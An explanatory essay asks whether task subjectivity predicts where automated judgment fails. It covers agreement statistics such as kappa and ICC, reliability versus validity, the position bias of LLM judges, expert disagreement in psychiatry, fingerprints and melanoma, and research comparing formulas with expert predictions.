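# Does task subjectivity predict where automated judgment goes wrong?

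## What do "objective" and "subjective" mean when a judgment is automated?

An automated judgment is a classification, score, prediction or decision about a case that a machine produces without a person judging that case first. Spam filters, credit-scoring formulas and language models that mark exam answers all make such judgments. Organisations that use these systems have to decide which judgments to automate, and a common rule of thumb is that machines can safely apply objective criteria, while subjective judgments should stay with humans. Under this rule, a machine could check whether a household's income falls below the threshold for a benefit or whether a tax return arrived before the deadline, but a person should grade an essay or choose between two job candidates. Some laws similarly bar officials from automating decisions in which they have discretion.

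The rule of thumb is partly a prediction that the failures of automation should be concentrated in the more subjective tasks. Testing it requires fixed definitions of "subjective" and "failure". A criterion is objective if someone can check whether it was applied correctly without relying on the judge's opinion. For example, anyone with the payslips and the benefit rules can redo the income calculation. A judgment is subjective if competent people can reasonably differ on it because no agreed check settles it.

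### Four meanings of "subjective"

In everyday usage, which is looser, calling a judgment subjective may mean that nothing makes it true or false except how people respond. Rotten eggs smell unpleasant because people find the smell unpleasant, and no chemical analysis could show that they are all mistaken. Yet nearly everyone agrees about rotten eggs, so a machine that predicted people's reactions to them would seldom be wrong.

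Calling a judgment subjective can also mean that a fact exists but there is no agreed way to establish it. Suppose a witness swears that the defendant threatened her in a conversation nobody else heard. Whether he did is a matter of fact, but the jurors have no way to check it, even if all twelve believe her.

"Subjective" often describes how a standard is written. A lease that lets the landlord enter on "reasonable notice" needs interpreting in a way that one requiring "24 hours' written notice" does not. But an open standard can still have easy cases. Any competent judge would find that a landlord who enters at three in the morning without notice has broken either lease.

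Finally, by "subjective" people may mean that raters disagree in practice. If ten people estimate the size of a crowd by eye from an aerial photograph, they will give different numbers, some of them far apart. Yet the question is factual, and anyone with enough patience can settle it by counting the heads.

Of these four cases, only the witness's story clearly meets the stricter definition. The jurors happened to agree, but they could reasonably have differed, and no check would have settled the question. The distinction matters to anyone who builds or audits a machine because each case has to be handled differently. They can ask people about the smell and use their answers, and they can count the crowd instead of asking for estimates. For the lease, somebody has to decide what "reasonable" will mean inside the system, either in a written rule or through the examples it learns from. The witness's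 story is the awkward case because the machine can be trained and tested only on other people's opinions.

Lay people do not seem to keep these meanings apart. Michel and Siegrist (2026), in *The Influence of Different Types of Trust, Perceived Objectivity, and Perceived Risk*, asked 923 Swiss adults to rate 17 tasks on a slider from 0 ("completely subjective") to 100 ("completely objective"). Delivering a court judgment averaged 63, the same as making a weather forecast, even though the next day's weather shows whether a forecast was right, while a judgment may depend on testimony that can't be checked and a statute that is openly worded. Grading a maths exam scored highest at 69, grading an essay averaged 51, and composing a song averaged 33. People also disagreed considerably about how subjective each task was, with a standard deviation of roughly 25 points on every task.

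### Four ways of going wrong

A program that scores loan applications can fail to predict a later outcome, such as when it approves an applicant who then defaults. In this case, the lender only has to wait for the ground truth, the answer or outcome that makes a judgment right or wrong.

An automated loan system can depart from human verdicts by refusing people whom experienced loan officers would have accepted. If those officers are poor at predicting who will repay, this could be an improvement rather than a failure. With an essay, there may be no later outcome to check the grade against, which leaves teachers' marks as the only available standard.

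Inconsistency is a separate fault, in which the same application gets different scores when it is submitted twice or with its documents in a different order. Another is harm that nobody detects or corrects. If the program wrongly refuses an applicant, the lender's books don't show the mistake as they would a default, because the applicant never receives a loan to repay.

A program can have one of these failures without the others, just as a judgment can be subjective in one sense but not another. A program that copied the loan officers perfectly would copy their bad forecasts too. One that gives the same score every time may be wrong every time. A program with a fairly high error rate and a working appeals process may do less lasting damage than a more accurate one with no appeals process.

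With four readings of each term, the rule of thumb could mean any of sixteen claims, some more informative than others. One is nearly true by arithmetic. When human raters disagree, no machine can match them all, so their disagreement limits how well any machine can score against them. That limit doesn't show whether machines forecast outcomes worse on such tasks or do more undetected harm. Anyone setting a policy on which decisions to automate mostly needs to know about the harm, which a study doesn't measure if it reports only agreement with human raters.

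### Measuring agreement

Inter-rater agreement is the extent to which people who judge the same cases independently reach the same verdict. Researchers measure it with statistics that they also use to compare a machine with people, or with itself on a second run. The simplest is percent agreement, the share of cases on which two raters agree, which can be very misleading when one verdict is rare.

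Suppose two caseworkers, A and B, each review the same 100 benefit claims and mark each one "suspicious" or "clear".

| | B: suspicious | B: clear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: suspicious | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| A: clear | 5 | 89 | 94 |
| Total | 6 | 94 | 100 |

They agree on 90 out of 100 claims. But they both cleared 89 of those, and two people who cleared nearly everything would agree most of the time even without reading the claims. They agree on one of the 11 claims that at least one of them found suspicious.

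Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It measures agreement between two raters after subtracting what chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each rater assigned verdicts at random in their own overall proportions. Caseworkers A and B each clear 94% of claims, so by chance they would both clear 0.94 × 0.94 = 0.8836 of them and both flag 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.0036. Adding these gives p_e = 0.8872, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.8872) / (1 − 0.8872), or about 0.11. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance level, so the caseworkers' 90% agreement is barely above chance. If they had each flagged half the claims and still agreed on 90%, chance agreement would have been 0.5 and kappa 0.80.

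Kappa depends on the mix of cases as well as the raters' skill, so a low kappa does not prove that the raters are careless. If two raters each have a 5% chance of misjudging any claim, independently of each other, they will agree on 90.5% of claims in any sample. Their kappa will be 0.81 if half the claims are fraudulent but 0.25 if only 2% are, even though their skill is the same. Kappas from tasks with very different mixes of cases are therefore hard to compare, which makes it difficult to rank those tasks by subjectivity.

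The choice of statistic matters in current work. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 LLM judges (large language models asked to score, label or compare texts or other work). On MT-Bench, a standard set of paired chatbot answers that human experts had compared, a judge with "85% agreement" had a kappa of only about 0.48. Chance agreement cannot explain all of that drop, because 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70 with two equally common verdicts and 0.78 with three. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to the benchmark's balanced mix of verdicts, but a balanced mix lowers chance agreement, which would make the gap smaller. A more likely reason is that their 85% excludes every pair the experts called a tie.

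Kappa measures agreement between two raters who assign labels. Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters and also with ordered or numerical scales. It compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance, and on an ordered scale it can treat a 4 against a 5 as less serious than a 1 against a 5. As with kappa, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

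For numerical scores, such as essay marks, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from the items and not from the raters. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard form, in which each score is the sum of an overall average, an effect of the item, an effect of the rater (some are harsher than others) and a leftover error. If the items differ a lot while the raters' harshness and the leftover error vary little, the ICC is close to 1. The paper's version measures absolute agreement, so it falls if one marker gives every essay two points less than another, even though their marks correlate perfectly.

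An ICC can describe one rater or the average of a whole panel, and the two figures can differ widely. Suppose the items contribute 4 units of variance, and harshness and error together contribute another 4. A single rater then has an ICC of 4 / (4 + 4), or 0.5. Averaging over twelve raters divides the variance from harshness and error by twelve, which raises the ICC to 0.92. So a study can report a "highly reliable panel" even if its individual members often disagree.

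### Reliability is not validity

All of these statistics measure reliability, which is whether repeated or independent judgments of the same case give the same result. Validity is whether a judgment measures or predicts what it is supposed to. Two examiners who marked essays only by length would have an ICC near 1, but their marks would be a poor measure of the writing's quality.

A judge that always chose the answer on the left would get a perfect score for repeatability. Norman and colleagues found something close to this in two of their 21 LLM judges. They showed each pair of answers in both orders, so a judge with no position preference would pick each position half the time. Qwen 3 8B picked its favoured position about 69% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash about 62%, yet both scored above 0.95 for giving the same verdict when the test was repeated. A repeat test alone would not have revealed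 their bias. The other 19 judges had weaker position biases, some close to zero, so the result doesn't apply to LLM judges in general.

Agreement within a group can mislead in the same way. Li and colleagues had 12 graduate students and six language models score the same 150 items, drawn equally from six benchmarks. The students formed a highly reliable panel on each of three grading scales, and so did the models. But the two panels agreed less with each other than either did internally. When two reliable groups differ, they are measuring different things, and further reliability statistics can't show which is closer to the truth.

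Validity still requires reliability, because a judgment that changes at random from one run to the next cannot track anything closely, but a reliable judgment can still be invalid. This makes the rule of thumb hard to test. Agreement statistics cover only one meaning of "subjective", that raters disagree, and two kinds of failure, departure from human verdicts and inconsistency. Checking whether a machine's judgments match outcomes requires data on those outcomes, and finding undetected harm requires someone to look for it.

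### What people believe about machines and subjective tasks

The best-known evidence that the public holds some version of the assumption comes from Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019), in *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*. They ran four laboratory studies with more than 1,400 people and two field studies with more than 56,000. Objective tasks, for them, involve quantifiable and measurable facts; subjective ones are open to interpretation and rest on personal opinion or intuition. (That runs several of the meanings above together, but it is probably close to how their participants thought.)

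In one field study, researchers placed four Facebook advertisements offering dating or financial advice from either a human or an algorithm. *Let the Machine Decide* (2019), their summary for marketing managers, reports that the dating advertisements had click rates of 2.1% for the human and 0.5% for the algorithm. For financial advice, the rates were 1.8% and 1.6%, which the researchers treat as no real difference.

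Their other experiments suggest that it is easy to change how objective a task seems. In one, participants could rely on an algorithm to predict the value of a stock index. Some had read that share prices depend on objective numerical indicators, others that feelings and intuition drive them. Reliance on the algorithm was 0.41 in the first group and 0.22 in the second, although the task was the same. The gap nearly disappeared among participants who had first read that algorithms can compose music and recognise emotions. According to Boston University's summary of the research (2020), an advertisement for algorithmic matchmaking also drew more clicks when it told readers that quantifiable data is the best way to choose whom to date. If an advertisement can change how objective a task seems, that impression is an unreliable basis for deciding what to automate.

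Rated objectivity also fits poorly with whether anyone can check the answer. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (Bo, Mok and Anderson, 2026) reprints the earlier study's tasks in order of rated objectivity. Predicting whether an offender will reoffend is rated less objective than playing the piano or writing a news article, although the prediction can later be checked against police and court records. People trusted the human expert more than the algorithm in 77% of the tasks, so the preference for humans extends to many tasks rated as more objective.

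The Swiss survey suggests that the stakes matter too. Michel and Siegrist also asked how much of each task AI should do, from 0 (all human) to 100 (all AI), and how risky an error would be. Across the 17 task averages, people wanted more AI where they saw more objectivity (a standardised coefficient of 0.8) and less where they saw more risk (−0.7). Together, the two ratings accounted for half of the variation. Seventeen data points is a small sample, but the two tasks with equal objectivity ratings illustrate the difference stakes can make: respondents would give AI 62% of a weather forecast and 22% of a court judgment.

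Perceived objectivity plays a smaller part in a much larger synthesis. In *AI aversion or appreciation?*, Qin and colleagues (2025) pooled 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants, all comparing attitudes or behaviour towards AI with those towards humans. They proposed that people prefer AI only when they think it more capable than a human and see no need for the decision to be tailored to the individual. Where both conditions held, people leaned towards AI, with a Cohen's d of 0.27 (d is the gap between two averages, in standard deviations). Otherwise they leaned towards humans, with a d of −0.50. People tend to prefer AI even for some tasks that most would not consider clerical, such as estimating the art period of a painting, an example given by MIT Sloan.

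The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* contains a more direct test. Thirteen coders rated 93 decision contexts for how far each involved logical reasoning and how far it involved emotions. Neither rating helped to predict where people would prefer AI. In the analytical, unemotional contexts, where the popular view expects people to welcome machines, the average preference was −0.17, slightly in favour of humans and not clearly different from zero. This does not overturn the experiments of Castelo and colleagues, because "analytical" is only a stand-in for "objective" and outside coders supplied the ratings. The findings can be reconciled because Castelo and colleagues traced their effect mainly to a belief that algorithms are ineffective at subjective tasks. That belief is about capability, one of the two things that mattered in the meta-analysis.

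In other recent work, the aversion is modest and depends on the setting. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled 440 effect sizes from 76,142 people and found an average effect of −0.21. They think consumer resistance to AI changes quickly and is often an artefact of how researchers study it. In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, Antoniou (2025) had people evaluate answers to objective and subjective economics questions, and the participants did not systematically favour the human answers.

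These studies recorded trust, clicks and stated preferences, not how well the machines did the tasks. People can be wrong about where machines fail, and they may be slow to find out. Castelo and colleagues report that when a task seems subjective, people are less inclined to believe that an algorithm outperforms humans, even after seeing evidence that it does.

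## How far do human experts agree, and does that limit a machine?

Disagreement between raters is the easiest everyday meaning of "subjective" to measure. If the usual labels of "subjective" and "objective" are a good guide, experts should agree closely about fingerprints and tissue samples, where there is a fact to find, and much less about depression or the right price for an insurance policy.

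### Psychiatric diagnoses and insurance premiums

American psychiatrists diagnose from the DSM, a manual that sets out which symptoms a patient must have for each disorder. Before the fifth edition came out in 2013, researchers tested its draft criteria at eleven academic centres. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013) reports the results. The researchers randomly assigned each patient to two clinicians, who interviewed the patient separately in their usual way, without knowing any earlier diagnosis. The interviews were four hours to two weeks apart, according to a companion paper, *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part III*.

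The trials produced usable figures for 23 diagnoses. Clinicians agreed well on major neurocognitive disorder, which includes dementia (kappa 0.78), and on post-traumatic stress disorder (0.67). They agreed less on schizophrenia (0.46), major depression (0.28) and generalised anxiety disorder (0.20). For mixed anxiety-depressive disorder, a proposed new diagnosis, the kappa for adult patients was almost exactly zero, the level expected by chance.

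Clinicians may have agreed about how a patient felt despite the low figure for depression. Many patients had several disorders. The researchers describe how one clinician might diagnose PTSD, depression, anxiety and alcohol problems in the same patient, while another attributes all the symptoms to PTSD, so that they agree only on the PTSD diagnosis.

Agreement also varied a lot between hospitals that used the same written criteria. For bipolar I disorder, kappa was 0.73 at the Mayo Clinic and 0.27 in San Antonio. For mild neurocognitive disorder, it was 0.76 at the Mayo Clinic and 0.18 at UCLA. The patients and clinicians differed between sites, and kappa depends on the mix of cases, but differences this large make it hard to assign a diagnosis a single level of subjectivity.

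The interview method matters too. *Test-retest reliability of the computer-assisted DIA-X-5 interview for mental disorders* reports a kappa of 0.77 for major depression among 60 people who took a standardised, computer-guided interview twice. The study measured depression at any time in a person's life and had different participants, so standardisation alone does not explain the difference from 0.28. A more reliable diagnosis is also not necessarily more valid.

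The best-known measurement of expert disagreement outside medicine comes from an insurance company, where the psychologist Daniel Kahneman ran a "noise audit". *Noise* (2021), which he wrote with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, uses the term for a test in which many professionals judge the same cases independently and the organisers measure how far apart the answers are. Kahneman's account, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Bias has been overestimated at the expense of noise* (2019), describes the cases as realistic, routine requests to insure financial firms against fraud. About 50 specialists read a case and put a dollar value on it.

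As Kahneman explained on the podcast Freakonomics, the measure is the difference between the premiums set by two randomly chosen underwriters, divided by the average of the two premiums. If one asks for $100,000 and the other for $176,000, the difference is 55% of the average. The median difference in the audit was also 55%, according to a passage of the book reproduced by Econlib, an economics website. The most common answer from 828 executives asked how much variation they expected in such judgments was 10%. *How noisy is your company?* (strategy+business, 2021) reports that the company's claims adjusters did little better than its underwriters, with a median difference of 43%.

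These percentages can't be converted into a kappa or an ICC. If some policies were worth $10,000 and others $10 million, underwriters who differed by 55% would still put them in nearly the same order, and their ICC (on a logarithmic scale, at least) would be high. If all the policies were worth about the same, the ICC would be low. The audit shows that the choice of underwriter greatly affects what a customer pays, but it doesn't show where underwriting belongs in a ranking of tasks.

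Underwriters also have little chance to correct themselves. In *Try to design an approach to making a judgment* (2022), Kahneman told Frueh that they never find out whether a premium was right, yet they grow more confident with experience. He thinks this is because they begin to agree with their own earlier decisions.

### Fingerprints and skin lesions

Whether two prints came from the same finger is a matter of fact, and researchers can build a test with known answers. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) gave 72 examiners 25 pairs of prints each. Each pair had a latent print, the kind people leave by accident at a crime scene, and a clean print from a known person. The examiners had judged the same pairs about seven months earlier, but nobody told them this. They could decide that the prints matched, that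 they came from different fingers, or that there was too little information to tell.

Examiners repeated 89% of their correct identifications and 91% of their correct exclusions. The published counts give a kappa of about 0.79 for pairs from the same finger and 0.64 for pairs from different fingers. Those counts leave out the decisions that examiners got wrong the first time. Examiners changed most of those decisions, so including them would lower the kappa for same-finger pairs.

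Examiners rarely reversed a conclusion outright. Of 265 correct identifications, 20 turned into "no conclusion" on the second attempt and 9 into exclusions. Most of the inconsistency was about whether a print held enough detail to support a conclusion. Ulery and colleagues note that no absolute criterion exists for that decision, so they treat the collective judgment of experts as the best available standard. The disagreement is therefore mostly over a part of fingerprint comparison that has no checkable answer, and less over whether two prints came from the same finger, which can be checked. This gives some support to the rule of thumb, although the distinction here is between parts of a task rather than whole tasks.

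Specialists might object to calling fingerprint comparison objective. Swofford and Champod (2021) place it among the forensic methods that critics fault for relying on subjective interpretation, in *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence*. Whether two prints come from the same finger is an objective fact, but examiners determine it by expert judgment without a numerical threshold.

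Pathologists also agree less on some diagnoses than on others. In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists’ diagnosis of melanoma* (Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues, 2025), eight pathologists with a median of 34 years' experience reviewed the same images of 792 suspicious skin lesions and sorted each lesion into one of four groups: invasive melanoma, non-invasive melanoma, mole or something else. All eight agreed on 53.5% of the lesions, and the overall kappa was 0.70. For non-invasive melanoma, an early stage of the cancer, kappa was only 0.43, and all eight agreed on 10 of 73 cases.

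Agreement drops similarly in breast pathology. In *Progress in Medicine* (2015), the pathologist Andrew Beck describes a study that found 96% agreement on invasive cancer but 48% on benign lesions with atypical cells.

The table puts the kappas side by side.

| Judgment | Comparison | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints from the same finger | Same examiner, seven months apart | 0.79 |
| Major neurocognitive disorder | Two clinicians, separate interviews | 0.78 |
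| Skin lesions, all types | Eight pathologists, same images | 0.70 |
| PTSD | Two clinicians, separate interviews | 0.67 |
| Fingerprints from different fingers | Same examiner, seven months apart | 0.64 |
| Schizophrenia | Two clinicians, separate interviews | 0.46 |
| Non-invasive melanoma | Eight pathologists, same images | 0.43 |
| Major depression | Two clinicians, separate interviews | 0.28 |
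| Mixed anxiety-depressive disorder | Two clinicians, separate interviews | 0.00 |

The labels "psychiatric" and "forensic" carry some information about how far experts agree. The median kappa across the 23 psychiatric diagnoses is 0.46, well below the pathologists' 0.70, and the lowest figures all come from psychiatry. But kappa for individual psychiatric diagnoses ranges from chance level to 0.78, which is far wider than the gap between the two professions, so the label alone is a weak guide to how far experts will agree on a given judgment.

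The study designs also favour the supposedly objective tasks. The pathologists all saw identical images, whereas a patient may tell two psychiatrists different things. The fingerprint figures compare examiners with their own earlier decisions, and examiners agreed less with one another. When an examiner had made an identification but rated the comparison as difficult, the same examiner repeated the identification 69% of the time, and a different examiner made it 55% of the time.

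### The ceiling on agreement with people

We can calculate how far disagreement between raters limits a machine's score. Suppose people and a machine both mark a set of essays. A person's mark is H = T + E, where T is the average mark the essay would get from a very large pool of raters, and E is how far this rater departs from that average on this occasion. The reliability of the human marks, r_H, is the share of their variance that comes from T. The machine's mark is likewise M = S + F, where S is its average over many runs and F is how far this run departs from that average. The reliability of the machine's marks, r_M, is the share of their variance that comes from S.

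If E and F are random errors, unrelated to each other or to S and T, then M and H can rise and fall together only because S and T do. Dividing the covariance of S and T by the standard deviations of M and H gives:

corr(M, H) = corr(S, T) × √(r_M × r_H)

No correlation can exceed 1, so the machine's correlation with the human marks cannot exceed √(r_M × r_H).

If human marks have a reliability of 0.5 and a machine always gives the same essay the same mark, so that r_M is 1, the ceiling on their correlation is √0.5, or about 0.71. Even a machine that perfectly reproduced the rater pool's average would correlate at only 0.71 with a single rater. Two human raters would correlate at 0.5, so a machine can agree with a rater more closely than another rater does.

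Averaging several raters raises the reliability of the human marks, and with it the ceiling. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k raters, where r is the reliability of one:

r_k = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

| Raters averaged | Reliability of the average | Ceiling for a perfectly repeatable machine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
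| 10 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

The less reliable each judge is, the more judges a panel needs to reach a given reliability. If we treat the kappa of 0.28 for major depression as the reliability of one clinician, two clinicians together would reach 0.44, and it would take eleven to pass 0.80.

The ceiling can make machines look worse at subjective tasks than they are. Suppose a machine's scores correlate at 0.60 with those of single raters on essays, where the raters' reliability is 0.5, and at 0.80 on another task, where reliability is 0.9. The ceilings are the square roots of the reliabilities, 0.71 and 0.95. Dividing each correlation by its ceiling gives about 0.85 for the essays and 0.84 for the other task. The machine follows the consensus about equally well on both, and the gap between 0.60 and 0.80 comes from the lower reliability of the human essay marks.

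This correction requires knowing how reliable the human ratings are. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers have validated LLM judges against human ratings without examining those ratings closely enough. For example, they looked at three papers in which LLM judges rated the fluency of summaries from one popular benchmark. Only one paper used the same definition of fluency as the human raters.

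The ceiling also depends on the machine's errors being unrelated to the rater's. If a machine learns from one teacher's marks and is tested against the same teacher's marks, it can pick up that teacher's quirks and score above the ceiling calculated from agreement between teachers. It can also exceed the ceiling by luck in a small sample.

Yes-or-no labels have a simpler limit. If 60% of people call a post offensive, the best single answer is "offensive", which matches a randomly chosen person 60% of the time. *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis* (Lu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) used three datasets in which three to six people had labelled each text. On average, 76% of annotators chose the majority label for sarcasm, 75% for positive or negative sentiment and 83% for offensiveness. A machine that gives one label per text cannot match a randomly chosen annotator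 in those datasets more often than that. It could still score 100% against the majority label, so an accuracy figure is hard to interpret without knowing which comparison it refers to.

### When a machine can beat the people it learned from

The ceiling doesn't stop a machine from being more accurate than the people who supplied its labels.

Suppose a true answer exists, each rater finds it 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. A majority vote of three raters will be right 78% of the time, and a majority of nine 90%. A machine can gain in a similar way even if only one person labels each case, because it learns from many similar cases. If doctors mislabel 30% of harmless moles at random, "harmless" is still the most common label for moles of that kind, and a machine that learns the most common label will avoid repeating most of the mistakes. This is one reason some formulas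 outperform the experts they imitate.

The method fails to the extent that raters make the same mistakes. The fingerprint data include both shared and unshared mistakes. In the earlier test, examiners made six false identifications, and no other examiner who saw the same pairs made the same mistake. Six cases are a small sample, but the result suggests that a second examiner would catch most false identifications.

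Missed matches were different. The 72 examiners wrongly excluded 8.8% of the same-finger pairs they compared. If these errors were independent, a second examiner would repeat roughly 9% of them, but Ulery and colleagues estimate 19%. Some pairs evidently mislead more than one examiner, and a machine trained on the examiners' verdicts could learn some of the same errors.

When a bias runs through all the labels, collecting more of them makes predictions steadier but doesn't remove the bias. Kahneman gave Frueh the example of predicting crime from arrest records. Because arrests are racially biased, he said, predictions based on them will be too.

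Even a careful panel's labels may be wrong. Haggenmüller and colleagues used the pathologists' majority vote as ground truth, but 72 lesions had no majority, so the most experienced panel member decided. That person diagnosed invasive melanoma more often than anyone else on the panel, and gave 37 of the 72 lesions that label. The researchers have released the dataset partly to help others develop diagnostic AI. A machine trained on it will learn one expert's threshold for some of the hardest cases. Nobody can find out which of the early lesions would have spread, because doctors had already removed them for biopsy.

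If a task has no true answer, a machine can't be more accurate than its raters. It can still predict their average opinion better than any one of them could, though that average may not be the right standard. With a reliability of 0.5, a single rater's marks correlate at 0.71 with the average of a very large pool, while a machine's could in principle approach 1.

### Disagreement as information

Barbara Plank, a computational linguist, argued in 2022 that it is often a mistake to treat departures from the average as error, as we have so far. She proposed the term "human label variation" for cases in which people plausibly give different labels to the same item. She argued that datasets, models and evaluations should preserve this variation because it is informative.

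Lu and colleagues trained language models to give a label, an explanation and a confidence score, and rewarded them when the confidence matched the split among annotators. If three out of five people find a post offensive, the ideal output is "offensive" with a confidence of 0.6. If a model answers "offensive" with a confidence of 0.95, it is off by 0.35, so its calibration score is 0.65 out of a possible 1. The researchers report that the training brought the models' confidence closer to the human split without making their labels worse.

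Experts can disagree for several reasons. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein distinguish differences in how severe judges are overall ("level noise"), differences in how judges respond to particular cases ("pattern noise") and changes in one judge from one occasion to the next ("occasion noise"). A lasting difference in how people respond to a joke may reflect a point of view that deserves to be heard, but someone giving the opposite answer a week later for no reason probably doesn't.

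Asking the same people twice helps to separate these causes. When fingerprint examiners judged pairs from different fingers, they disagreed with themselves about 70% as often as they disagreed with each other. So most of that disagreement came from borderline cases that individuals could not judge consistently, and it need not be explained by rival schools of thought. A dataset that records each person's answer only once can't show this.

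The main practical objection is that many decisions need a single verdict. A moderator either removes a post or leaves it up, and a surgeon has to decide whether to cut out more skin. In the interview *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Sibony says that variability is sometimes desirable, but if two doctors give a patient different diagnoses, at least one must be wrong.

An organisation can still use the disagreement before it makes a decision, for example by sending contested cases to a second reader. In the melanoma study, one hospital required two people to check every melanoma diagnosis. Its original diagnoses differed from the expert panel's in 5.7% of cases, compared with 17.5% to 19.3% at the five other hospitals with enough cases to compare. The hospital also used extra imaging and tissue stains, so the second reader may not account for the whole difference.

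Criminal sentencing is harder because there may be no correct answer. Econlib quotes the book's account of a 1977 survey in which 47 judges recommended sentences for the same burglary. Their answers ranged from thirty days and a $100 fine to five years in prison. Some of that range may reflect defensible views about punishment, which a legislature would want to know about, but it also makes a defendant's sentence depend heavily on which judge hears the case. Kahneman told Frueh that judges resist attempts to make sentencing uniform, partly because of a tradition that justice is whatever an experienced person decides with full knowledge of the circumstances.

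## What did comparing experts with formulas find?

No later event can show which of the 47 judges chose the right sentence for the burglar. But a parole board predicts whether a prisoner will offend again after release, and within a few years the records show whether it was right, at least about crimes that come to light.

In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess used such records to test a simple count of facts against the judgment of two prison psychiatrists. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes the method. Burgess listed 21 facts about each prisoner, such as his age, his type of offence and whether he had ever held a job, and gave him one point for each favourable fact. Of the 68 men with at least 16 points, one committed another crime. Of the 25 men with fewer than five points, 19 did.

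Burgess also compared the count with two psychiatrists' predictions for men who had appeared before the Illinois Parole Board. When the psychiatrists expected a man to keep to his parole, the first was right 85% of the time and the second 80%. When they expected a violation, the first was right 30% of the time and the second 51%. With a cut-off of ten points, the count was right 86% of the time when it predicted that a man would keep to his parole and 51% when it predicted a violation. It equalled or beat both psychiatrists on both kinds of prediction, even though they could answer "uncertain" in hard cases and the count had to classify everyone.

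Paul Meehl, a clinical psychologist at the University of Minnesota, collected comparisons like this in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. In clinical prediction, an expert, such as a doctor, parole officer or admissions tutor, combines the information about a case in their head. In mechanical prediction, also called actuarial or statistical prediction, a fixed rule or formula combines the information. A fair test gives the expert and the formula the same information about the same cases, then scores both against what happened. Meehl limited the comparison to questions with a short list of possible answers, such as whether a patient will respond to a treatment. He thought clinical expertise was indispensable for open-ended questions.

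The book reviewed twenty studies, and the formulas consistently did better. According to Swofford and Champod, Meehl looked back in 1986 on nearly 90 studies, on subjects from football results to liver disease, and found barely half a dozen that favoured the clinician even weakly.

### Seventy years of results

The most cited synthesis is a meta-analysis of 136 studies that William Grove and colleagues published in 2000. Formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. According to Recht, the formula was clearly better in 46% of the comparisons, the two were about equal in 48%, and the expert was clearly better in fewer than 6%. Experts did at least as well as the formula in more than half of the comparisons, so "formulas beat experts" is too strong a summary. But when the two are about equally accurate, the formula is still the better choice where it is cheaper to run.

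Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues reached a similar result in 2006. The statistical method did better in 52% of 48 comparisons, the clinician did better in 10%, and the two performed similarly in 38%. Palo Alto University puts the average gain in accuracy at 13% overall and 17% for predictions of violence or crime. A newer, pre-registered meta-analysis, *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments*, includes only studies that compared the tools directly with unstructured judgment. It covers 45,673 judgments of the risk that someone would offend. Total scores on the tools again predicted offending significantly better than unstructured judgment did.

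Hiring and university admissions are a harder test of the rule of thumb, since many managers believe they can recognise a good candidate. In 2013, Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues pooled 25 samples from 17 studies in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*. They matched the information available to the experts and the formulas as closely as they could and tried never to give the formula anything the expert lacked, though many of the experts had extra information. The table shows how well each method's predictions correlated with later results.

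| Outcome | Formula | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| University grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic results | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The formula had the higher correlation in 24 of the 25 samples. The exception was a 1964 study of 38 students, in which faculty ratings had a correlation of 0.74 and the formula had 0.54. Kuncel and colleagues estimate that a firm hiring about three in ten applicants loses roughly a quarter of the benefit of its selection system if people combine the results by judgment instead of by formula.

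These averages may slightly overstate the formulas' accuracy. A formula fitted to one group of people partly reflects chance patterns in that group, so it predicts less well for the next. Kuncel and colleagues corrected for this in two ways. Under the stricter correction, which assumes that nobody refines the weights as new data arrive, the formula's advantage disappeared for two of the outcomes, although the experts did not outperform it.

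### Why formulas win

Psychologists explain the gap with the lens model. It compares two weighted sums of the same clues: the one that best predicts the outcome, and the one that best reproduces the expert's judgments. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, give the equation that connects them:

r_a = G × R_s × R_e + C × √(1 − R_s²) × √(1 − R_e²)

The expert's accuracy, r_a, is the correlation between the judgments and the outcome. R_e is how well the best weighted sum of the clues predicts the outcome, and R_s is how closely the expert keeps to one set of weights. G is the correlation between the weighted sum that best predicts the outcome and the one that best predicts the expert's judgments, so it is high if the expert usually gives each clue roughly the right weight. C is the correlation between the parts of the judgments and the outcome that these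 sums don't explain, so it captures any insight the sums miss.

Suppose an admissions tutor predicts students' results from their grades, a test score and a reference. The best weighted sum of these correlates with the results at 0.60. The tutor's usual weights are close to the best ones (G = 0.90), but the tutor departs from them a good deal (R_s = 0.70). If those departures don't help predict the results, C is zero and the tutor's predictions correlate with the results at 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.60, or about 0.38.

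A formula that applied the tutor's usual weights every time would raise R_s to 1 and accuracy to 0.90 × 0.60, or 0.54. Correcting the weights as well would add only another 0.06. In this example, most of the lost accuracy comes from treating similar applicants differently, such as by giving the reference great weight for one student and ignoring it for the next.

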